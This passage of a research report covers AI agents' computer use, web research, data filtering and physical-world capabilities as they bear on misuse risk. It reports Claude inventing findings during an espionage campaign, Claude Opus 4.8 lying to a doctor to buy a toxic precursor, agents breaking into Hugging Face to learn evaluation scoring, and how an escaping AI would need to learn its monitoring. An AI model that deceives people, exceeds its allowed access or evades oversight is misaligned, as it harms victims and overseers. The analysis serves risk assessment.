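Developers can also improve repair by changing a model's harness, the software that supplies its context, tools and checks, without changing the model itself. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor. The manager chooses the next subtask, and the executor carries it out, starting from a fresh context. The auditor then inspects the result but cannot change it. The manager marks work as complete only when the auditor has confirmed it, so an executor's false claim of success doesn't become the basis for later steps.

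With the same underlying model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, the new harness raised the completion rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on 114 tasks that mix graphical programs with typed commands, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on a set of command-line tasks. In one run without the harness, the agent recognised that a dialog box was not responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the harness, the manager recorded the obstacle and sent later executors to find the missing evidence instead.

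These comparisons test the whole arrangement, so the auditor may account for only part of the improvement. The extra checking more than doubled the amount of text processed on the mixed tasks but reduced it by 24% on the command-line tasks. Ma and colleagues also found smaller gains, and some losses, on short analytical tasks where the difficulty lay in a single step. Rejecting a wrong answer does not give the model an ability it lacks. Even with the harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed only 8.3% of 108 harder desktop tasks.

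A model's repair rate can change after release, because anyone who can run the model in their own harness can add an auditor. Such engineering already seems to matter in cyber misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that high-risk actors differed from low-risk ones in how they orchestrated AI, rather than in technical skill.

### Feedback in different hazard domains

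Even an agent that is excellent at repairing mistakes needs some sign that it has made one and a chance to try again. The hazard domains differ a good deal in both respects.

| Activity | How mistakes show | Chance to try again |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Error messages and failed tests appear at once | Almost unlimited |
| Network intrusion | Failed commands are visible, but alarms may not be | Discovery may end the attempt |
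| Laboratory work | Results come late and can have several causes | Each attempt costs time and materials |
| Fraud | A victim may become suspicious without saying so | Rare with the same victim |

A real intrusion campaign shows how errors can limit autonomy. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while human operators chose targets and approved major steps. But Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims carefully, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

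Some of these errors are much easier to detect than others. A false password fails at the first login, but recognising that a supposed secret is already public requires knowing what is public. Better checking might therefore quickly remove part of the obstacle these errors create, but not all of it. The human share of the work doesn't show how much Claude's errors hindered the operation, because the operators were also making strategic decisions. PC Gamer reported that some cybersecurity critics were sceptical of Anthropic's account.

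Attackers have since automated more of the cycle. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the 2025 group's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One Russian espionage group had agents monitor whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild the malware when they did. Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such automation is.

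In laboratory work, finding out why something went wrong is often harder than noticing that it did. It may be obvious after several days that an experiment has failed, but the cause could be a contaminated sample, a wrong measurement or a flawed plan. Laboratory troubleshooting tests measure whether a model can tell such causes apart. Even a correct diagnosis doesn't make the next experiment run faster, so a repair that takes an agent minutes in software could take weeks in biology.

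A fraudster who loses one victim can try the next and learn from failures across many conversations. That helps with large numbers of small frauds, but much less with a single valuable victim whose trust took months to win. An AI system hiding from its operators might not notice a mistake before they shut it down.

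## What does operating a computer like a person make possible?

Shops, banks and social networks design most of their services for people looking at a screen. An AI agent that can use those screens can use almost any service a person can, without help from the company that runs it. By late 2026 the best agents matched or beat people on short computer tasks, and millions of people had set up an agent that could act in their accounts. The same ability makes some kinds of fraud and online abuse cheap to automate. It matters less for network intrusion, where typed commands have worked better than clicks.

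### How a computer-using agent works

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop for agents that operate phones. At each step the model receives the user's goal, a list of allowed actions, a current screenshot and a record of its last few actions. It chooses one action, such as tapping a point or typing text. A separate program performs that action on the phone and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model chooses "finished".

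The model has to turn an intention such as "press Publish" into a position on the screen, a skill called visual grounding. On the web, an agent can also read the page's underlying structure, which labels buttons and fields. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that neither the screenshot nor the structure is complete. The structure can reveal what a button means when its appearance doesn't, while the screenshot shows the layout.

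Software more often reaches a service through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that the service's owner provides for other programs. The owner decides which functions to include and who may use them. A screen-using agent can get around this limit by using any function that an ordinary customer can see. For example, Sun and colleagues note that the web version of Douyin, a Chinese video service, has no direct messaging. An agent that operates the phone app can still send direct messages.

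Agents can also control a computer by typing commands into a text window called a terminal. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, gave models the same malicious tasks with a terminal and with a graphical screen. GPT-5 completed 42% of the tasks with the terminal and 21% with the screen, while Llama 3.3 70B completed 65% and 17%. Ability explains only part of the gap, because models also refused more often when they used the screen. But they sometimes got lost there too, for instance by opening an unrelated program and failing to leave it. Most of the tasks were the kind an intruder would carry out, which suggests that difficulty using a screen was not what limited models in cyberattacks.

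Models have since become much better at finding the right place to click. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items in crowded professional software, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Short tasks

The best-known test of computer use is OSWorld, which researchers at XLANG Lab released in April 2024. It gives an agent a working Linux computer and 369 everyday tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, then checks the final state of the machine. When the test came out, humans completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page.

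Models passed the human score within two years. In March 2026, the blog Future Humanism (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 scored 75% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. By August, the top system had reached 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

These numbers overstate how well agents can replace a person at a desk. The median task took people about two minutes. The human figure comes from the original tasks, and XLANG Lab has since rewritten most of the instructions and scoring checks, so people might do better on the current version too. Epoch AI reviewed the test and found that 15% of the tasks needed only a terminal and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%. About 10% had serious errors, and about 10% depended on live websites that could change. If those errors remain, 90% may be close to the highest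 meaningful score.

Scoring errors can also make agents look worse than they are. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 recorded failures from five tests of web and desktop use and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of cases the agent had succeeded, and in 4.7% the task was impossible. They judged none of the 24 verdicts wrong on WorkArena, which tests office workflows, but 21.7% wrong on WebArena, which tests web use. If 10.7% of failures are successes, an agent with a recorded score of 60% has a true score of about 64%, assuming its recorded successes are all genuine. The audit covered only failures, so it could not check that assumption.

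### Longer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced the short tasks with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim through an old company portal. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and respond to a message that arrives partway through and changes the task.

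Each task in the test has about 27 checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, while full completion requires passing them all. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of tasks. It had scored 83.5% on the older, shorter tasks. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard later listed Claude Opus 5 at 77.67% partial and 44.33% full completion. These figures imply that Opus 5 got about 60% of the available credit on the tasks it failed to finish, though an expense claim completed to that extent might still not be paid.

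Models have also become faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra reached a partial score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI estimated the times by simulation and used only the tasks that work offline, so its scores are not directly comparable with Snorkel AI's.

The agents that XLANG Lab tested usually failed because they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, or skipped the final check, and rarely because they couldn't click or type. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in older tests, where poor planning and missed feedback caused more failures than poor clicking. Operating the screen is therefore becoming less of a bottleneck than persistence and error repair, at least in software that behaves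 normally.

### Agents in people's accounts

Two large companies released personal agents to the public in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate on a user's behalf. It keeps working after the user closes the app. It asks before sending an email or buying something, and can pay with a single-use card number. According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, Muse can do lower-risk tasks without approval and build its own connection to any service with a public API.

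Each of OpenAI's Dots agents has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI extended them from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and that users in the United States can approve purchases inside ChatGPT. OpenAI also plans to give each Dot an email address, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

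More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of the people who set up Muse used it daily (Сизов, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, 2026), which would be roughly 2.5 million people.

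Such numbers make it harder for a website to treat automation as a sign of abuse. The restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A shop that did the same would turn away paying customers. If it allows agents, it has to judge them by what they do, and a scammer's agent may look much like anyone else's until the victim complains.

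An agent can also do damage when its user means no harm. OpenAI tested models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour and recorded bad outcomes in 22.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. It ran the tests without the extra protections its products normally include.

### Willingness and ability

A model can fail a harmful task because it refuses or because it lacks the ability. The difference matters for forecasting risk, since an attacker may be able to get past a refusal by modifying an open-weight model or rewording the request.

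Tian and colleagues separated ability from refusal in their benchmark, CUAHarm. Half of its 104 tasks require an agent to do something harmful on a computer, such as disabling a firewall or stealing credentials. A program then checks whether the harm happened in an isolated test machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 90% of these harmful tasks and refused 2%, without any special wording to get around its safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 59.6%. On harmless tasks of the same structure and difficulty, Claude refused none and succeeded on 82.7%. Most of its failures on the harmless tasks must therefore reflect limited ability, while the additional 23 percentage points of failure on the harmful ones mainly reflect refusal.

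Models can become less likely to refuse malicious requests when they have tools. As a chatbot, Claude 4 Sonnet refused 96% of a separate set of common malicious requests and had a 4% success rate on them. Its success rate rose to 21% when it acted as an agent.

Sun and colleagues moved the test to real phones and commercial apps. They based 144 starting tasks on violations disclosed by authorities or news media, including scams, harassment and fake reviews, and expanded them into 1,381 variants to test refusals. They then ran five agents on 50 tasks from start to finish. A person approved each action and blocked the final harmful one, such as tapping "send". A run blocked at that step still counted as a success. The last column below shows each agent's successes divided by the number of tasks it did not refuse.

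| Agent | Refused | Completed | Completed when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14% | 86% | 100% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 20% | 78% | 98% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 6% | 25% |

When Gemini and Seed failed, it was almost always because they refused. GPT-5.4's last figure is weak evidence that the model was less able, because it covers only 12 tasks and the tasks the model refused may have differed in difficulty. GUI-Owl, which has only 8 billion parameters and can run on a home computer, never refused. It recognised 68.8% of the harmful instructions as harmful when asked to judge them, but still carried out almost all of them when asked to act.

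Fraud was among the easiest categories. In a stricter test on all 144 tasks, where the agent had to match a recorded sequence of actions exactly, GUI-Owl completed 68% of the fraud tasks, compared with 48.6% overall. Many fraud tasks involved ordinary actions such as sending a message or posting contact details, which also makes them hard to refuse. At the first step, Gemini refused 7.2% of harassment tasks but only 1.4% of fraud tasks. Agents did worse at manipulating reviews and reporting rivals in bulk, which are also useful in influence operations, because these tasks required working through several menus. Seed completed 8.3% of the tasks in that category.

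The fraud tasks mostly stopped at reaching the victim. They did not test whether an agent could keep someone's trust for weeks, or whether real people would pay.

### Do criminals need it?

People already commit these offences without agents, as the cases behind Sun and colleagues' tasks suggest. A criminal can write a script that posts the same message thousands of times, or hire people to post it. If either option is cheap enough, computer use fails the third condition for a shared unlock, because scripts or hired workers already supply the skill.

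Sun and colleagues' cost figures allow a rough comparison with hired labour. A person took 78 seconds per task on average, or about 46 tasks an hour. Those 46 tasks would cost about $9.90 with Gemini-3.1-Pro, at $0.215 each, and about $1.70 with Seed-2.0-Pro. A worker paid less than $9.90 an hour would be cheaper than Gemini, and also faster, because Gemini took more than five minutes per task. GUI-Owl took 58 seconds per task on a single consumer graphics card and could run all night. Even with its 78% success rate, it would complete about 48 tasks an hour, roughly as many as a person.

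Labour costs are therefore a serious objection to the claim that expensive commercial agents enable fraud, but a weak objection to the same claim about small open-weight models. Agent costs are also falling. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost.

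Scripts work better than agents when every action is the same, but worse when a page changes or each victim needs a different approach. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 posted an advertisement for a ticket scam under messages about a concert, then read a target's profile and past posts to write a personal follow-up. A script could have posted the advertisement, but writing the follow-up required a person or a language model. Agents that operate phone apps also avoid some of the signals that websites use to detect automated browsers.

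Computer use therefore mainly changes how many fraud and harassment attempts a criminal can make. None of these tests measures how often criminals use agents this way. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 was real misuse of an agent, but its purpose was intrusion, so it is weak evidence about demand among scammers.

Buying dangerous goods is different because a single purchase may be enough. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, deceived an online doctor into issuing a prescription, and ordered and paid for a precursor of a highly toxic substance. A fraudster could use the same skills of filling in forms and deceiving a stranger. But a person could have told the same lie in a few minutes, and whoever received the package would still need the knowledge and laboratory skill to make a weapon.

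An AI system needs this skill more when it has no human accomplice. It could use services that offer an API from a terminal, but many sign-up pages, shops and message systems can only be used through a screen. Even an AI that can fill in a sign-up form may fail the form's checks. In Dong and colleagues' audit, tests meant to keep out automated visitors were among the obstacles that made some web tasks impossible.

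## Can AI agents find out what they do not know?

Some developers try to make a model safer by keeping dangerous subjects out of its training data. This works only while the model can't look the subject up and use what it finds. The best agents now answer about nine in ten questions on a well-known test of difficult web research, so this protection is weaker than it was. It is weakened most in fields such as cyberattack, where the missing knowledge is online or quick to discover by experiment. Biology is harder for an agent because experiments are slow and much of the know-how is unwritten.

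### How search undoes ignorance

Suppose a task requires ten facts. A model remembers each one with probability *m*, and if it doesn't remember a fact, it finds it with probability *g*. Its chance of having any one fact is *m* + (1 − *m*)*g*. If the facts are independent, its chance of having all ten is that number to the tenth power. The table compares an ordinary model that remembers 80% of the facts (*m* = 0.8) with a filtered model that remembers 20% (*m* = 0.2).

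| Chance of finding a missing fact | Ordinary model has all ten | Filtered model has all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 0.00001% |
| 50% | 35% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 82% | 43% |
| 99% | 98% | 92% |

Without search, the ordinary model is about a million times as likely as the filtered one to have everything it needs. Once both can find 99% of what they lack, the gap almost disappears. But in the table, every fact is equally easy to find. If nobody has published one of the ten facts, even a perfect search won't find it, so the model would have to work it out or discover it by experiment.

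### Noticing gaps, searching and judging sources

An agent has to notice that it lacks a fact before it will search for it, and models have often invented an answer instead. On an internal hallucination test, OpenAI recorded rates of 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The test covers misleading claims a model makes about its own capabilities, so the lower rate is only indirect evidence that Astra notices gaps in its knowledge of a subject.

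The evidence about searching is much better. The best-known test, BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. *LakeQA* (2026) explains that the question writers started from a known fact and added conditions until nothing else met them all. They checked that a few simple searches didn't reveal the answer and made a question harder if another person could answer it within ten minutes.

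In November 2025, the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* called robust reasoning across the web a major unsolved problem. OpenAI now reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web search ability. The open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 91.2%, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Anyone with enough computing power to run Kimi K3 can therefore roughly match the best search ability measured by BrowseComp, without a developer monitoring what the model looks up.

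Some of these answers may have leaked. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that BrowseComp questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs. Corrections to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* suggest that copying leaked answers during the test has little effect on the score. Anthropic found 11 more problems that a team of Claude agents had solved in unintended ways. When it removed the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved 8, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. This check can't detect answers that a model saw during training.

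Agents do much worse on a harder successor, *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026), which has 423 questions in 13 languages. About 64% require something other than text, such as a video, map or scanned book. One question requires the agent to find a moment in a video of a driving game, work out which real street it shows, identify a bank there and look up a figure in that bank's 2010 pay report. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest of the five models tested, with 31.7%. Using their built-in search, all the models failed on the same 58% of the questions.

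People found these questions difficult too. On a sample of 30, native speakers who could search the web without AI help answered 15 correctly, and Gemini answered 13. They had 8 correct answers in common, so between them they answered 20. The people spent an average of about 90 minutes per question, while Gemini averaged about 18 minutes across the full test. Changing the search tool raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 19.2% to 26.7% but lowered Gemini's to 22.2%. Aji and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

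There is less evidence on whether agents can tell good sources from bad ones. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes BrowseComp-Plus, a test that replaces the live web with a fixed collection that includes plausible but unhelpful documents. Another test, SealQA, uses conflicting or misleading search results. High scores on BrowseComp don't establish that agents can judge sources, because an agent can check a candidate answer against the conditions in the question. Practical research often offers no such check. If two published methods contradict each other, trying both may be the only way to learn which one works.

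### Training a model to be ignorant

Finding a document helps a filtered model only if it can understand and apply what it reads. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this as part of a study of how well filtering pretraining data protects open-weight models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one using all the data and the others using filtered versions.

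To build the filter, the researchers used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful uses). More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further review. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, screened the rest. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more key terms, about 8% of the pretraining data.

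O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and built a second version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and they showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

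The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models, which means training them further on a smaller set of text. After about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, the filtered models had improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing cost would not stop many attackers, but the difficulty of getting good data might. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biology documents they used came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on datasets and tests. But they acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

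Filtering failed when the researchers gave the models the missing information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers that a non-expert would find hard to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract.

A technique called circuit breaking resisted this attack better. It trains a finished model so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when it is given examples of the unwanted subject. This made models worse at answering even when they were given the abstract, but fine-tuning, including on ordinary Wikipedia text, quickly removed the effect.

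| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the removed subject | Mostly holds | Fails | Mostly holds |
| Supplying a passage with the answer | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Fine-tuning and then supplying a passage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The passage test covers only the last part of research. The model didn't have to notice that it lacked information, search for it or reject a bad source. BrowseComp covers searching, but it starts from a precise question. A filtered model might not know enough about a subject to ask the right question, which would leave some protection that neither test can measure. An experienced user could remove that protection by supplying the question.

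### The 2026 reappraisal

When *Deep Ignorance* came out, Casper said in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". The study itself was more cautious about search, but the researchers played down the danger in a footnote. They reasoned that an attacker who could give the model a search tool could also use that tool directly, so the model would offer limited uplift.

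This argument assumes that finding a document is most of the work. An agent can also read hundreds of documents, combine them and act on the result, which a search engine can't do. In autumn 2026, O'Brien, the study's lead author, said the footnote had relied too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025 (O'Brien, 2026). O'Brien can already code but still gets a lot of help from Claude agents that run experiments around the clock. O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or supply the missing text. A robust solution would stop a model both from learning the subject and from reasoning about it when someone supplies the text, and O'Brien thinks nobody yet knows how to build one.

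The Chinese company Moonshot has since tried filtering on a much larger model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), it removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping the model's general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded most of the time and beat its predecessor.

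The most likely reason is that attacking software uses much of the same knowledge as writing it. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that a model with enough related knowledge and reasoning skill can work out what its developers removed. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that harmless abilities can combine into a dangerous one that no single training document explains. The most dangerous material may be easier to separate in biology, where *BioTIER* (2026) proposes excluding a narrow set of topics that make up a tiny share of biomedical knowledge. But a smarter model could fill in more of the missing knowledge, and *Deep Ignorance* used small models that were not competitive even for their size.

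Filtering also removes harmless text, which makes models less useful to legitimate users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of what it flagged belonged to the target. Developers can restore some of the lost knowledge for approved users, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that they can do this without retraining the model from scratch.

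Filtering can still be a useful extra safeguard for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could give only trusted users access to a restricted database. The developer can also monitor or block searches. None of these measures works once anyone can download the model and connect it to a search tool.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use without putting it fully into words, such as recognising by eye that a cell culture is unhealthy. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and the groups that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one.

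Authors leave some of this know-how out of papers only because they have no room or reason to include it. A model may learn it from other sources, such as manuals, theses and discussions of failed experiments. Other know-how depends on manual and visual skills that come with practice, so a beginner may still be unable to perform a delicate movement after a model has described it correctly.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well models advise on practical problems of this sort. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) collected 322 questions about things that go wrong in virology experiments, choosing ones whose answers are hard to find online. Many include images. To get a question right, the test taker must select every true statement from a list and no false ones. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3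 scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the virologists, and xAI later reported about 60% for Grok 4.

The experts also did badly on the questions that use only text, where Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert baseline of 21.1%, so images don't explain their low scores. The strict scoring probably explains more. If every question had five independent statements, the experts' average would correspond to judging each statement correctly 74% of the time, compared with 85% for o3 and 90% for a model that scored 60%. The models do lead the experts, but by less than the headline scores suggest.

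These results show that models can supply a good deal of know-how that specialists lack. But in the VCT, someone has already noticed the problem, recorded it and picked out the relevant details. A beginner at the bench might photograph the wrong thing or not realise that anything had failed. That may help explain why models from mid-2025 did not significantly change how many of 153 novices completed a core set of tasks in a real laboratory.

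### Learning by trial

An agent that can't look something up may be able to discover it. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with unfamiliar games whose rules the agent must work out by playing, without instructions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, with Astra using its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI had changed two settings for Astra's run, and the setup can greatly affect scores. ARC Prize, which maintains the test, later measured the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

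Cybersecurity tests show the same ability in a hazardous field. OpenAI tested its models on software flaws from the previous three months, which they were much less likely to have read about in training. GPT-6 Astra turned 39.0% of them into working attacks, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. On an older set of flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 78.5%. The older flaws may be easier, but familiarity may also have helped, and Astra relied on it less than Sol did.

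Learning by trial requires more than repeated attempts. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, it would have solved about 96% within four. Many failures therefore came from tasks that it kept failing, as in METR's tests. To solve these tasks, an agent has to learn from one attempt what to change in the next.

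How fast an agent learns this way depends on how long each experiment takes. An agent that can test an idea on a copy of a program in five minutes can run about 2,000 tests in a week, one after another, and many more in parallel if it rents more computers. If a biology experiment takes a week, the agent gets one result in that time. Running more at once requires more materials, equipment and people, and the next step may still have to wait for the first result.

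Much of the knowledge useful for fraud is about how particular people react, and an agent can't fully learn this from documents. It can learn this from its own attempts, but each one takes hours or days and may lead someone to report the fraud.

An AI system trying to escape control would need to know how its developers monitor it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* discusses removing text from training data if it describes such monitoring or the traps that test whether a model misbehaves. An agent with web access could look up the published methods, but the details of a company's own monitoring are usually private, and probing it might trigger an alarm. Agents have already tried hard to get similar private information. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

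Better search and reasoning could therefore remove the knowledge barrier to cyberattacks some time before they remove it in biology. Biological work may still speed up somewhat, because a model can suggest better experiments and automated laboratories could run more of them with fewer trained people.

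## Can AI systems get things done in the physical world?

An AI system can plan an experiment or a delivery on a computer, but a person or machine has to carry it out. It can send instructions to an automated laboratory, control a robot, or pay or persuade a person to do the work. Automated laboratories have already run tens of thousands of experiments that a language model designed. Robots still fail most tasks they haven't been trained for. People can do nearly any physical job, and software can now hire them online, although few of the advertised jobs seem to have led to paid work.

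### Laboratories that run experiments to order

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely. The customer describes an experiment in machine-readable form, robotic arms and liquid dispensers carry it out, and the customer receives the data. The machines handle standard plates in fixed ways, so the person or program designing the experiment needs no manual skill.

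An early demonstration was Coscientist, which chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built around GPT-4 in 2023. Given a plain-language request for two well-known types of chemical reaction, it looked up suitable conditions and wrote the code for a liquid-handling robot. The first version of the code used a wrong command for the heating device, but Coscientist consulted the robot's manual and corrected it. The reactions produced the intended compounds, although people still moved the plates between machines.

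In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a much larger experiment, in which GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). The method mixes the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA and other ingredients. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts, and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston tested the mixtures. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

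GPT-5 designed 29,527 different mixtures over six rounds, and the whole project tested about 36,000. The best one made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 another group had recently reported. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. These figures come from follow-up tests that people did by hand in small tubes. Another improved mixture produced detectable amounts of nine of twelve other proteins.

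The "autonomous lab" still depended on people. They prepared the bacterial extract, loaded and unloaded materials, and wrote all the software instructions that ran the machines. When GPT-5 proposed new ingredients, staff bought the ones they could find. After early results varied too much between identical samples, they changed several solutions so the machines could dispense them accurately.

The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after staff had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract and GPT-5 had gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the other group's paper. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's own reasoning.

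GPT-5's designs were reliable once software had checked them. Only two of the 480 plates it designed in the six rounds had fundamental flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every sample containing only two sugars. But the team had asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail the automatic check, so the low error rate reflects the checking software as well as GPT-5.

OpenAI argues that the bottleneck in much of life science is how many rounds of experiments a team can get through. Automation eased this by running many tests at once. The six rounds took six months and averaged about 160 new mixtures a day, even though each mixture usually had to incubate for 20 hours. This approach suits problems with many possible recipes and a quick, automatic way to measure success.

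### Screening customers and orders

Companies that make DNA to order commonly screen both the customer and the order. Customer screening checks that the buyer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the product. Order screening compares the requested DNA sequence with those of regulated pathogens and toxins, and specialists review worrying matches.

These checks cover only one input to a biological project, and not ordinary chemicals, general laboratory equipment or a technician's labour. A cloud laboratory can also screen its customers and review their experiments, but it would have to judge the purpose of a series of experiments, which is harder than checking a sequence. AI agents complicate this further, because an agent may decide what to order through a legitimate researcher's account.

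The automatic check in the Ginkgo project tested whether a design was valid and whether the machines could run it. It also limited GPT-5 to ingredients that staff had approved, and a laboratory could use the same kind of limit as a safeguard.

### Robots outside familiar settings

A robot could in principle work in an ordinary building, without the fixed equipment of a cloud laboratory. Most general-purpose robot systems use a model trained on recordings of robots performing tasks. The model takes in camera images and an instruction and produces a stream of movements.

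Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes one of the more capable models of this kind. The company asked a robot running the model to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. After a few false starts, the robot completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company later found two training recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, so the appliance wasn't completely new to the model.

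The same model folded shirts on a pair of heavy industrial arms, even though all its laundry training had come from other robots. It succeeded as often as experienced human operators who were using those arms to fold shirts for the first time. The model can therefore transfer some skills to a new robot, but it can still fail with an unfamiliar kitchen appliance.

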